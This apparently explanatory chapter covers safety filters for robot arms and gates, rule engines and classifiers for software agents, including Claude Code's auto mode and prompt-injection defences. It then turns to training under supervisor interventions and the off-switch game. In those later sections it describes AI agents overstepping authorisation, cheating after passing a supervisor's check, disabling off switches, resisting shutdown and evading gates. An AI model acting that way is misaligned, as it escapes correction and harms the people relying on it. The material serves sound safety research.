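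The delay in tracking matters more when the hazard moves faster. The filter updates the hazard's position every fifth command, or every quarter of a second. The simulated hazards moved at 5 centimetres a second, so they could travel just over a centimetre between updates. A person's hand moving at 2 metres a second, the speed assumed earlier for the carton, would travel 50 centimetres in the same time.

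Better perception would prevent only some of the collisions. In one moving-hazard condition, the robot collided in 22.44% of runs when the filter used its own estimates, and in 18.43% when the simulator supplied the hazard's exact shape and motion. The filter doesn't cover part of the arm or anything the gripper is holding. In six of 624 runs, the vision-language model gave the hazard a plausible but wrong name, so the filter guarded a different object. These errors barely changed the overall collision rate, but in those runs the filter completely failed to protect the intended object.

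The most serious gap appears when the limits conflict. For example, a hazard might come between the gripper and the forearm, so that moving one away brings the other closer. The quadratic program then has no solution, and Agarwal's current implementation executes the policy's original command unfiltered and records the event. Agarwal names a safe fallback as future work, and the filter is not safe to run near people without one.

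### Guarding the whole arm, or asking the policy what to avoid

*VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) protects the whole arm and whatever it is holding from collisions. The software divides the workspace into small cells and uses lidar and depth cameras to mark the occupied ones. It then solves Poisson's equation to get a smooth function that is zero on every surface and positive in the space between, like a sheet pinned down at the obstacles and pushed up elsewhere. This gives a barrier function for any arrangement of objects, so nobody has to specify which object is dangerous. The filter applies the barrier condition at hundreds of points on the arm and the held object.

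Smaller grid cells take longer to process. A one-centimetre grid across the whole workspace took 262 milliseconds, far too long for the arm. A coarse grid across the whole workspace, with a fine one only around the task, took 8.5 milliseconds.

In their simulations, the robot arm collided in 8.8% of runs with this filter, 27.0% with AEGIS and 76.9% with the policy alone. When the filter didn't cover the held object, its collision rate rose to 23.3%. Despite the fewer collisions, the arm completed slightly fewer tasks without a collision using this filter (52.1%) than using AEGIS (54.4%). Sometimes the policy kept reaching for an object that the filter blocked it from touching. A shop that wants mugs packed might see little difference between the two filters, but a person working beside the arm would much prefer the one with a third of the collisions. Wilkinson and colleagues also demonstrated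 their filter on a real arm while a person and a ball repeatedly got in its way, but they didn't report a failure rate.

In *Your Model Already Knows*, Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead take information from inside the policy. Attention heads determine which parts of the input the network uses, and they found one that reliably concentrates on the object the arm is about to approach. Their filter treats every other object as an obstacle and updates all the positions at every step. With moving obstacles, the arm collided in about 27% of runs, compared with 71% under a filter that located the obstacle only once, at the start. With stationary obstacles, their filter did slightly worse than the simpler one, which had the advantage of exact information from the simulator.

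This design makes the constraint layer depend on the policy it is meant to constrain. If the policy mistakes a wine glass for the mug and reaches for it, the filter stops protecting the glass. Taking the target from the written instruction would avoid this failure but would require another model to find the object in the image.

Park and colleagues tested their filter only in simulation. It guards only the hand, and they describe its barrier as a practical margin, not a formal certificate. The added software takes 49.3 milliseconds on average, within a budget of 50, so any step more than 0.7 milliseconds slower than average will overrun. If the filter finds no safe command, it falls back to an emergency stop.

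### Choosing a fallback

An emergency stop is a good fallback for a robot arm among stationary objects. If the hazard is moving, the stopped arm may still get hit, though usually less hard than if it had kept going. Sometimes retreating along the path it has just taken is better, since that path was clear a moment ago. If the arm has pinned somebody's hand, it should release the pressure.

Designers should choose the fallback before they design the monitor, because the monitor has to keep that fallback available. If a car's fallback is to stop in its lane, the monitor has to preserve only a stopping distance. If the fallback is to pull over, the monitor also has to preserve a gap in the next lane and a clear place to stop, which will restrict the car's normal driving more.

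A fallback also helps little if it depends on a component that has failed. A car that loses its cameras can still brake in a straight line, but it can't find a lay-by. One solution is to have several fallbacks and use the best one that still works.

Barrier functions can help when a machine is already outside its safe set, for instance because the latest camera image shows an obstacle closer than expected. h is then negative, so the condition dh/dt ≥ −αh requires it to rise, and the filter steers the machine back towards the safe set. This works only if some available command satisfies the condition, so the machine still needs a fallback for when none does.

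### Filters in service

The best-known filter in regular use is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which the US Air Force began fitting to F-16s in 2014. It repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled upright and pulled up hard, and compares that path with a stored map of the terrain. If the path comes too close to the ground, the system takes control and performs the manoeuvre. In 2016 a student pilot passed out in a hard turn, and the system pulled his aircraft out of the resulting dive. The Air Force credits it with saving more than ten pilots.

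It is a predictive filter with a single fallback. Its designers put "do no harm" and "do not impede" ahead of avoiding collisions, because pilots would switch off a system that interrupted normal flying. It waits until the last moment to intervene, which keeps false blocks rare.

The policy in this case is a human pilot, but the theorem of Hsu and colleagues applies to any source of commands. Whatever issues its commands, a packing arm is harder to keep safe than an F-16, because it has to detect obstacles as it works, some of them are people, and no single manoeuvre gets it out of every dangerous situation. The ground under an F-16 doesn't move and the Air Force has maps of it, engineers know precisely how the aircraft responds to its controls, and pulling up nearly always works.

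Driverless taxis face similar problems at higher speeds. In *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025), Waymo describes a learned model that generates the car's trajectory and an onboard layer that validates the trajectory before the car follows it. Because the layer checks a whole trajectory rather than a single steering command, it can account for where the car will be in a few seconds.

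The same model also supplies signals for the validation. This saves computation, but if the model fails to detect a pedestrian, that person could be missing from both the plan and the validation. An independent estimate, for example from radar alone, would be less detailed but less likely to miss the same person.

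## Enforcing constraints on software agents

Software agents avoid most of the timing problems that make robot filters hard to build, because an action such as a refund can usually wait while a gate checks it. The difficulty is establishing whether the refund is allowed, which may depend on who the customer is, what the shop has already paid out, or what someone meant by a vague request.

### One refund through a gate

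Suppose Ana's mug arrives broken and the shop's agent requests a refund of £18 on order 5127. Under the rules set out earlier, the gate can approve up to £50 a month for each customer, and larger refunds wait for a supervisor. Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, describe a gate for calls of this kind. Applied to Ana's refund, it would work roughly like this:

1. The gate parses the call. It checks that the refund tool exists and that the order number and amount are present and well formed.
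2. It fetches the facts from places the agent can't edit. The order and earlier refunds come from the shop's database, and Ana's identity check comes from the gate's own log. A line in a tool's output that claims the customer has approved the refund doesn't count as evidence.
3. It evaluates the rule. Ana has proved her identity, the order is hers, she paid £18, and the shop has refunded her £20 so far this month. The new total is £38, which is within the limit.
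4. It allows the call, and records the refund as under way before contacting the payment service. A second request for the same refund then fails, even if the service hasn't answered yet.

If the order had cost £40, the new total would be £60. The gate could refuse the call, rewrite it to £30, or send it to the supervisor. Rewriting it would leave Ana £10 short, so sending it to the supervisor is better. Rewriting makes more sense when only one value is acceptable, such as the card the customer originally paid with.

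The database might also fail to respond at step 2. If the gate treated a missing record as "no earlier refund", the failure would allow the payment. LeanGuard therefore treats missing or malformed data as an error rather than a "no", and refuses the call if any relevant check returns an error.

Some calls also need the customer's agreement. LeanGuard ties each confirmation to one action, its arguments and the state of the records at the time. The confirmation expires once the action runs, so agreement to an £18 refund can't authorise a £180 refund or a second £18 refund. The proofs behind the gate don't cover the step that turns a conversation into a record of consent. In the experiments, a language model performed this step and sometimes mistakenly produced false evidence that a customer had agreed.

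### Rule engines

A rule engine is an ordinary program that applies written rules to each call, so the same facts always give the same decision. In AgentSpec, by Wang, Poskitt and Sun, a rule consists of a trigger, a condition and an enforcement action, for example "when the agent requests a refund, if the customer is unverified, block it".

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, argue that rules of this sort miss violations that depend on data held behind the tools. The rules in their own engine, Agent-C, can query that data. One says that a refund must go to the payment method on the order's record or to a gift card. In a test, a simulated customer who had paid by credit card demanded the money through PayPal, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to comply although its prompt forbade it. With Agent-C in place, the agent refused and passed the case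 to a human. (The published rule is slightly looser than the shop's written policy, which accepts only a gift card that the customer already has.)

Agent-C also acts earlier than most gates, while the model is still generating the call. An SMT solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical conditions can all be true, tests whether adding the call to the history would break a rule. If it would, Agent-C goes back and has the model generate something else. This requires the model's probabilities for each word, which commercial providers don't expose, so with their models Agent-C has to regenerate the whole call.

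LeanGuard has three kinds of rule. *Permits* name the actions an agent may take, *requirements* add conditions, and *forbids* rule actions out. A call passes only if at least one permit applies, every relevant requirement holds, no forbid applies and no check fails with an error. If a designer forgets to write a permit, LeanGuard refuses the action. Sankar and colleagues wrote the engine in Lean 4, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs, and proved that it allows a call only when the formal meaning of the rules does. The proof doesn't show that the rules match the company's policy, that the database is accurate, or that every call goes through LeanGuard.

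LeanGuard was tested on 278 retail, airline and telecom tasks from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, with five Qwen models of 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. Its rules took up 583 lines. Without LeanGuard's gate, the agents executed at least 33 forbidden calls that changed data, and with it they executed none. The paper acknowledges that the design guarantees this result, because the gate runs only the calls that its rules admit.

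The gate refused 1,702 calls in 2,780 runs, but many of them would have done nothing anyway, such as requests for tools that the agent doesn't have. The figure of 33, however, is a lower bound, because the recordings don't show whether a customer had confirmed a change. Task success fell from 72.7% to 68.9% when the gate simply refused, and to 70.9% when it also gave a reason, though the smaller drop could be due to chance. Almost all of the loss was in retail. A language model that judged the runs against the full written policy found violations in 9.7% of runs without the gate and 6.5% of runs with the gate and its explanations. Some of the remaining cases were the judge's mistakes, and others broke rules that the formal version left out.

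In tests by Kamath and colleagues, open-weight models followed the rules in 38% of runs without a guardrail, 82% with AgentSpec and 100% with Agent-C. The comparison between the two engines needs the same care, because Agent-C again enforces the rules that the test measures, and AgentSpec's score depends partly on how well the developers of a competing engine configured it.

### Tracking where data came from

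A rule engine can check that £18 is within the limit, but not why the agent chose that order. If the order number came from an instruction planted in a product review, the number itself may still pass every check. Data-flow designs therefore record where each value came from.

The best-known system for enforcing constraints on software agents is CaMeL, from *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025). One language model reads only the user's request and writes a short program of tool calls. A second model reads untrusted text, such as emails, but has no tools and can only return values to the program. An interpreter runs the program, labels each value with its source and permitted recipients, and checks the labels before each call. A malicious email could still supply a wrong delivery address, but it couldn't add a refund call to the program.

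The program must be written before anything reads the untrusted text, so the design suits tasks whose steps the user's request already determines. It works poorly for a request like "do whatever the attached letter asks".

A rule engine can borrow part of this idea. One airline rule in *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) requires a refund amount to come from an earlier lookup of the same reservation. This also catches values that the agent has made up, which can be a common fault. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) found that invented identifiers accounted for over 93% of one small model's violations in retail tasks, and it proposes a gate that refuses any identifier that no earlier tool call returned. In the shop, the gate would also have to accept order numbers that customers type themselves. A value with a known origin can still be wrong, for example when the agent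 looks up the account number of the wrong Ana.

### Permissions in the called system

The payment service can enforce its own limits, which still hold if the gate has a bug. These limits must be narrow to be useful. In LeanGuard's second test, each permission specifies the actor, record, operation, destination, maximum amount and expiry time, and an action must match a permission exactly.

That test used DTap, a set of simulated applications with attacks on the agents that operate them. The agents had permission to read the customer's own records and public data but not to change anything. Direct attacks, in which the user's own message contains the harmful instruction, succeeded in 57.9% of runs without the gate and 5.9% with it. For attacks hidden in the data, the figures were 22.3% and 3.8%. But completion of harmless tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%, because most of those tasks require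 changing something. In the telecom application, where few harmless tasks require changes, completion stayed at 75% while successful direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%. Removing write access therefore barely affects an agent that only answers questions but makes one that issues refunds nearly useless.

The gate still let 289 attacks through, but it did not admit a tool call that changed anything in any of them. The harm was in the agent's reply, such as a wrong bill amount or a request for card details on a false pretext, and no check on tool calls can stop that.

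Permission systems are also too coarse for many of the rules people want. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examines the security rules that developers write in the instruction file for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. An automatic count estimated that Claude Code's built-in controls cover 16.6% of these rules, but the study's human labels suggest that the true share is well below that. Permission patterns match things like commands and file paths, so they can't check a rule like "Never commit secrets", which depends on what a file contains.

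### Learned classifiers

A classifier can judge content and intent, at the price of making mistakes. It usually gives each action a score, and the gate blocks the action if the score is above a threshold. Ray's second theorem sets out the best that any such check can do. It assumes that the mix of proposed actions stays the same whatever the gate does. For each rate of misses there is then a lowest possible rate of false blocks, and no combination of classifiers that uses the same information can go below it. The best rule blocks an action when

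P(what the gate observes | harmful) / P(what the gate observes | harmless)

is above a cut-off. Suppose the shop's gate has only the amount of the refund and the age of the account to go on, with these invented figures:

| | Share of harmful refunds | Share of harmless refunds | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| New account, large amount | 60% | 5% | 12 |
| New account, small amount | 30% | 15% | 2 |
| Old account, any amount | 10% | 80% | 0.125 |

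Blocking only the top row misses 40% of harmful refunds and blocks 5% of harmless ones. Blocking the top two rows misses 10% of harmful refunds and blocks 20% of harmless ones. A more capable model can't reduce misses to 10% while still blocking only 5% of harmless refunds unless it has more information, such as whether the courier has a signature for the parcel.

Choosing a threshold with a statistical guarantee requires a set of known harmful cases. Ray calibrated 23 classifiers on 132 short instructions, 35 of them harmful. When the target was to miss at most 5% of harmful instructions, the method made every classifier block every instruction, largely because the sample was too small. Only half of the harmful cases, 17 or 18, were used to set the threshold, and a 5% guarantee requires at least 19 even if the classifier catches them all. With a 10% target, one classifier missed 1% of the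 harmful instructions but blocked 78% of the harmless ones.

### Claude Code's auto mode

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a deployed classifier in unusual detail. Claude Code originally asked the user to approve each command or file change, but in auto mode a classifier decides instead. The figures below are Anthropic's own.

The agent can read files and edit those inside the project, where version control lets the user review the changes, without going through the classifier. Shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project go to the classifier's first stage, which outputs only yes or no and is instructed to err towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage works through the same information step by step and makes the final decision.

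| | False blocks, 10,000 real calls | Misses, 52 real overeager actions | Misses, 1,000 synthetic data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

An "overeager" agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised. In one case, a user asked an agent to clean up old branches (parallel versions of the code), and it began deleting branches from the shared server.

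Adding the second stage cuts false blocks by a factor of about 20 but lets through about two and a half times as many overeager actions. In a session of 200 calls, the first stage alone would wrongly block 17 on average, which few users would put up with. The two stages together would wrongly block an average of 0.8.

The 17% is much less certain than the 0.4%. With a sample of only 52, the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. The cases also came from sessions where an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards, so the sample excludes any that nobody noticed.

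In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as one the user had agreed to. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

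The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations because they might lead the classifier to allow a bad action, and tool outputs because they may contain planted instructions. As a result, the classifier can't determine whether a job number came from a search or the agent made it up, whereas a data-flow design records this. In Anthropic's tests, including the removed text worsened performance on the overeager actions. Removing the user's messages as well gave the fewest misses, but the classifier then blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

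This is consistent with Ray's theorem that extra information never makes the best possible rule worse, because a language model isn't the best possible rule and may use extra text badly or not at all. Ray showed this with pairs of identical actions, where the instruction came from the user in one version and from an untrusted tool output in the other. A model with 7 billion parameters rated the unauthorised version as riskier in 96.7% of pairs. A model with 3 billion parameters, given the same information, did so in 56.1%, barely better than guessing.

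Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a later round of hardening. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions and gave Anthropic a set of the successful ones. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more facts about the environment, such as whether a code repository is public and whether it holds unsaved work. The classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% across those attacks and a second set that Anthropic never received. On the second set, the new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

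Reliable facts about the environment can reduce both sorts of error at once. But Anthropic gives no false-block rate for the hardened version, so part of the improvement may reflect a stricter setting. The attacks were also much more malicious than Claude's ordinary mistakes, so the 7% figure can't replace the 17% figure.

Two other results in the announcement are weaker evidence about the classifier than they seem. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned, made 720 attempts to hijack the agent through planted instructions, and none succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But with every permission check switched off, the average success rate was still just 0.09%, so the models themselves resisted nearly all of the attacks. In the same evaluation, OpenAI's similar review mode had more attacks left to stop, and it cut the success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%.

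Anthropic also reviewed real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so differences in their work could explain some of the gap.

In August 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default, partly because paid testers had caught far fewer dangerous commands than the classifier. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that by November, interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

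### Why recorded scores mislead

Recorded actions are weak evidence about a gate, as they are about a policy, because they don't show what the agent would have done after a refusal. Ray proves that more recordings of the same kind can't close this gap. For example, two shop agents might each request a harmful refund. After a refusal, one apologises and stops, while the other requests a different harmful refund. This difference appears only when the agents run with the gate in place. Recordings made without a gate contain no refusals, so the two agents look identical in them and a classifier gets the same score on both.

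Ray also ran an agent through 949 test episodes without a gate and then with each of two classifiers:

| | No gate | 3-billion-parameter classifier | 7-billion-parameter classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded | 4.7% | 0.4% | 3.2% |
| Calls the gate stopped | – | 78% | 12% |
| Tasks completed | 25.4% | 18.0% | 24.3% |

The smaller classifier made the agent safer by stopping most of what it tried to do. The larger one's reduction in attacks could be due to chance. A separate comparison, which matched 389 runs with and without the gate, helps explain why. With the larger classifier, 29 attacks succeeded only without the gate, but 22 succeeded only with it. For the smaller one, the numbers were 34 and 5. A test on recordings would have counted the attacks the gates removed but could not have detected the ones that appeared after the agent changed course. To learn whether a gate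 helps, a developer should therefore run the same tasks with and without it, and compare the total harm and the number of tasks finished.

### What the agent does after a refusal

Sah and colleagues studied refusals in 2,970 runs of τ-bench with two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. In some runs, a verifier checked each proposed action. If it rejected one, it returned a reason and the agent could try again. The verifier intercepted up to 94% of the actions that broke the rules. Yet agents with a verifier completed the task without a violation in at most 5.3% of runs, and they used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes). Sah and colleagues call this overhead a "verifier tax" and conclude that agents seldom recover from a refusal.

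The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it looks. Without a verifier, the models completed the task safely in at most 2.6% of runs, so the verifier can't be the cause of the low figure. These agents failed most tasks with or without a rejection. Among the runs with a verifier, they succeeded (safely or not) in 21.3% of those where nothing went wrong, and in 18.7% of those where the verifier rejected something but no tool reported an error. On that comparison, a rejection lowered the success rate by less than three percentage points. The verifier was also the same small model as the agent, with a different prompt. After three rejections in one turn, the software executed the last proposal anyway. No working gate should do this, although it affected only 28 runs.

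Telling an agent why its call was blocked helps. With LeanGuard, one Qwen model that received bare refusals made 271 blocked calls for 141 different actions, because it often retried the same action. Across all five models, explanations reduced blocked calls from 983 to 719. With explanations, agents met the missing requirement and completed the action in 9.1% of cases, up from 5.5%. That is still low, but some of the refused actions should never go ahead, such as cancelling a ticket that the rules don't allow anyone to cancel.

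Sankar and colleagues also tried to repair refused calls without using the model. A program searches a list of small changes that preserve what the user wanted, and returns one only if it can prove that the rules allow it. They ran it on recordings of 1,613 refusals, of which 252 were due to a wrong value in the call. It found a repair for 88 of these, typically in 2 milliseconds. Of these repairs, 64 redirected a refund to the original payment method. No agent has yet received such a repair during a task, so the effect on task completion is unknown. The shop would also have to ask the customer before redirecting a refund, because the customer may have had a reason for wanting the money elsewhere.

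Soteria, a system built by He and colleagues, has the agent first write a plan as a flowchart of tool calls and the conditions for choosing between them. A conventional program then tries to prove that every path through the plan obeys the rules and that none reaches a dead end. In one example, a plan for cancelling a flight checked the age of the booking but not whether the passenger had already flown part of the journey, and the program rejected it before the agent called any tools. During the task, a monitor checks every call. If it blocks one, the agent can use the flowchart to see which steps are still available.

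Planning ahead also helps enforce rules about what must eventually happen, which a gate can't do. For a rule such as "after writing a file, read it back", the program can check that every successful path through the plan includes reading the file back.

On 207 tasks with four models, Soteria's agents broke none of its rules. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 88.0% of the airline tasks without a violation, compared with 56.0% under the best alternative. When He and colleagues added the monitor to agents that already had plans, violations fell to zero and neither of the two models they tried completed fewer tasks. So refusals need not reduce task completion much if the agent has another step it can take.

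Agents don't always complete more tasks with Soteria. On longer tasks involving files and documents, Opus completed 18.6% with Soteria and 30.2% without any guardrail, although it completed only 11.6% without a violation when it had no guardrail. Planning again at every turn of a conversation raised the cost of an airline task from $0.32 to $0.80. While auditing the results, He and colleagues corrected some rules and added others, so a company writing rules for tasks it hasn't seen should expect more gaps.

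Any of these systems needs a limit on retries. In auto mode, the agent receives the reason for a refusal and an instruction to find a safer approach rather than work around the block. After three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, the software passes the decision to the user, or ends the session if no user is present. Allowing some retries before that point also makes false blocks tolerable, because most of them lead to another attempt and don't end the job.

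### Undoing earlier steps

A gate may refuse an action too late to leave things as they were. For example, the agent may have already cancelled Ana's £80 order when the gate holds up her refund.

Sometimes the software can roll back, restoring the earlier state directly. Databases do this with *transactions*, groups of changes that take effect together or not at all. If the shop's software cancels the order inside a transaction, it can abandon the cancellation when a later step fails. But the transaction covers only the shop's own database, so it can't undo, for example, a payment that has already reached a bank. Version control can similarly restore earlier code, but only work that somebody has saved to it. Auto mode's classifier therefore now receives the state of the repository before a command that could discard unsaved work.

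Where rollback isn't possible, the shop can take a *compensating action*, a new action that reverses the effect of an earlier one. Garcia-Molina and Salem set out the standard scheme in *Sagas* (1987). The designer splits a long task into steps T₁, T₂ and T₃, and writes a compensating step for each, C₁, C₂ and C₃. If T₃ fails, the system runs C₂ and then C₁. For Ana, the compensating action would be to reinstate the order. Compensation doesn't restore the past exactly, because other people can act in the meantime. Somebody else may have bought the last set of mugs while her order was cancelled.

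The gate can prevent most of these situations by checking the refund before it allows the cancellation. If the refund needs a supervisor's approval, the cancellation waits too. A robot's safety filter likewise allows a movement only if the fallback will still work afterwards. Irreversible steps belong at the end of the sequence, after every check that might fail.

Compensating actions need their own permissions, or the gate may block the call that would correct the error. Running them from ordinary code is safer than leaving them to the agent, because the agent's misunderstanding may have caused the error.

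The hardest case is a payment request that gets no answer, because there may be no payment to reverse. Many payment services accept a unique reference with each request, so if the shop resends a request with the same reference, the service detects the repeat and pays only once.

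## Training a policy that will be constrained

A filter or gate changes what happens after the policy chooses an action, so a policy trained without one can end up in situations it never learned to handle. AEGIS, for example, pushed the arm's hand higher than it had gone in the training data. Developers can avoid some of these failures by including the constraint in training, and there are three main ways to do this.

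The simplest approach adds the constraint only at deployment. It requires no retraining and works with a policy that somebody else built. But the policy may keep proposing the same forbidden action, and the machine can then oscillate as the filter overrides each proposal.

In the second arrangement, the filter also runs during training, as part of the environment. The policy proposes an action, the filter corrects it if necessary, and the policy learns from the result. This prevents accidents in training too, as long as the filter works.

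In the third arrangement, the constraint is part of the training objective, so unsafe behaviour lowers the policy's score. Nothing blocks an unsafe action during training or afterwards.

### What the learner records when a filter steps in

Suppose the arm's hand is close to a glass during training. The policy proposes moving towards it at 30 centimetres a second, and the filter allows only 5. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, sort filters by how they deal with such an action:

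- *Masking* removes the unsafe actions before the policy chooses. If the policy gives "left" a probability of 50%, "right" 30% and "stop" 20%, and left is unsafe, masking rescales the other two to 60% and 40%.
- *Replacement* lets the policy choose, then swaps an unsafe action for a safe one, which may be a fallback or a random pick from the safe actions.
- *Projection* swaps an unsafe action for the closest safe one, as the arm's filter does here.

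After a replacement or projection, the training data needs an action to go with the result, and there are two candidates. This gives the developer four options:

| What the learner records | In the example |
|---|---|
| The proposed action | 30, with the reward for moving at 5 |
| The proposed action and a penalty | 30, with that reward minus a penalty |
| The executed action | 5, with the reward for moving at 5 |
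| Both | 30 with the penalty, and 5 without it |

Under the first option, proposing 30 and proposing 5 have the same result, so training doesn't teach the policy to stop proposing 30. Recording the executed action accurately shows what moving at 5 does, but some learning algorithms assume that every recorded action came from the current policy, and the executed action didn't.

Krasowski and colleagues compared these options on two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum and holding a small drone steady in gusts. They trained each of five learning algorithms ten times. Every filter prevented all violations, while the unfiltered learners still committed some after training had settled. Replacement earned more reward on average than masking or projection. For both replacement and projection, recording the proposed action with a penalty gave the fewest interventions and the highest reward, which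 exceeded the average for the unfiltered learners. Recording the executed action helped with projection but hurt with replacement, perhaps because replacement changes the action more.

Projection also puts the action on the edge of what is safe, which leaves fewer safe actions at the next step, and small rounding errors can leave the filter with no solution. Krasowski and colleagues recommend projection mainly to engineers who already have a barrier function or a predictive filter. Masking is easy with a short list of actions, but their version for continuous commands works only if the safe commands form a box centred on the full range.

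These are small stabilisation tasks, so the ranking may not hold for an arm. A random safe movement does little harm to a simulated drone, but it could spill whatever the arm is carrying.

### Learners that count interventions and learners that ignore them

Penalising blocked actions trains a policy to avoid being blocked. The policy can do this by behaving safely or by moving into situations where unsafe actions aren't blocked.

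Suppose a delivery cart pays 1 for each step and earns 10 on arrival. The short route takes 4 steps, but it passes a supervisor who halts the cart after 2 steps with probability 0.6. The long route takes 8 steps and nobody ever halts the cart there. A learner that counts the halts expects

0.4 × (10 − 4) + 0.6 × (−2) = 1.2

from the short route and 10 − 8 = 2 from the long one, so it avoids the supervisor. A learner that ignores the halts values the short route at 10 − 4 = 6 and takes it.

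The first learner chooses the long route whenever the chance of a halt is above one half. If it could disable the supervisor by taking one extra step, its expected reward would be 5, which is better than either route. The second learner ignores the halts, so it has no incentive to disable the supervisor and doesn't try to evade it. However, it earns only 1.2 per run on average, 0.8 less than if it accounted for the halts.

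Whether a learner takes the halts into account can depend on which action it records. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, estimates the value of each action in each state, assuming the learner will take the best available action at every later step. Halfway along the short route, continuing is worth 8, which is 10 for arrival minus 2 for the two remaining steps. If the learner records the executed action when the supervisor intervenes, the halt affects only its estimate for "stop", so "continue" stays at 8 and the route stays at 6. If it records the proposed action, the halts lower the value of "continue" to 0.4 × 8 = 3.2 and the value of the route to 1.2.

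*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) showed that interruptions don't affect the policy learned by Q-learning but do affect the one learned by Sarsa, a related algorithm. Sarsa bases its estimates on the action actually taken next, which may be the supervisor's. A modified version of Sarsa avoids this problem. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extended the Q-learning result to any rule for changing a policy's actions. The proof requires the learner to experience every action in every state repeatedly, so it doesn't cover a supervisor who always blocks the same action. It also covers only algorithms that store their estimates in a table, not large neural networks.

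One of their experiments gives a policy a choice between a simulated job and a real one. It can do either job honestly or exploit a flaw in the reward. If it chooses the real job, a supervisor first checks what it would do in the simulation, and aborts the run if it would cheat there. Honest work on the real job earns 2. In all 100 training runs, the learners settled on these strategies:

| Learner | Strategy | Reward |
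|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Chooses the real job, would cheat in both, gets caught | −3 |
| Sarsa | Chooses the simulated job and cheats | 1 |
| Evolution strategies | Chooses the real job, is honest in the simulation, cheats for real | 3 |

Evolution strategies try many versions of a whole policy and favour those with the highest total reward. Here they produced a policy that passes the supervisor's test and then cheats. Langlois and Everitt say Q-learning is arguably preferable despite its low reward, because the supervisor keeps catching it and so learns that the reward is flawed.

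Ignoring interventions isn't always right, though. In a second test, a robot could disable its off switch, and in a third, it could drink whisky that made its later movements partly random. Robots trained with Q-learning left the switch alone but drank the whisky, while those trained with Sarsa or evolution strategies avoided the whisky but disabled the switch. A developer can get the right behavior in both tests by having training ignore the supervisor's changes to the robot's actions but treat the whisky's effects as part of the environment.

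Langlois and Everitt didn't test policy-gradient methods, which developers commonly use to train language-model agents. These methods make an output more likely if high reward followed it. When the proposed action is the one recorded, they optimize total reward directly, so interventions should affect what the agent learns much as they do with evolution strategies. A shop that trains its agent this way, with a gate active during training, should check whether the agent has learned to make fewer improper refunds or to split them into amounts the gate approves.

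*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes another remedy, which is to change the reward so that the learner is indifferent to interruption. Whenever the supervisor halts the cart, the developer could give it a reward of 8, the same amount it would have received by continuing. The short route is then worth 6 whether or not a halt occurs, so the cart gains nothing by avoiding or disabling the supervisor, but it also gains nothing by keeping the supervisor's switch working.

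### The off-switch game

A policy might have a positive reason to accept interventions if it treated them as information. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) models this as a game between a robot and a person. The robot is uncertain how much an action is worth to the person. It can act immediately, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and let the person decide whether to switch it off.

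Suppose the action has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to the person and a 40% chance of being worth −8. Acting immediately is worth 6 − 3.2 = 2.8 on average. If the robot waits and the person blocks the action exactly when it would be bad, the average is 6. The robot therefore does better by leaving the switch alone, and the difference of 3.2 is the value of the person's judgement. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is never worse if the person decides rationally, and strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

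The incentive to wait disappears if the person decides badly enough. Someone who blocks half of all proposals at random reduces the value of waiting to 1.4, so the robot does better by acting at once. The incentive also disappears if the robot is certain of the action's value. If it is sure the action is worth 10 and expects the person to block a tenth of good actions, waiting is worth only 9. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this conclusion in some cases, such as a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which they say shouldn't give the toddler an off switch.

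In practice, the robot's certainty may be mistaken. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, constructs cases in which a programming error in the robot's model of what people value removes its incentive to obey a shutdown command just when people need it to. Carey argues for systems that shut down as long as one small, verified module works, even if the rest of the model is wrong. This resembles Anderson's requirement that a reference monitor be small enough to test completely.

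Other critics object to the model itself. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) considers the original's assumptions about the robot's beliefs and the person's errors typically unrealistic and replaces them with more general ones. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that this later version doesn't really model a robot that learns what the person wants. *Human Control* (2023) proves that such a robot will shut down when it should under four conditions. One is that the person never asks for an unnecessary shutdown. Another is that the robot knows everything the person observes, which rules out many of the cases where a supervisor is most useful, such as when a clerk has just spoken to the customer by phone.

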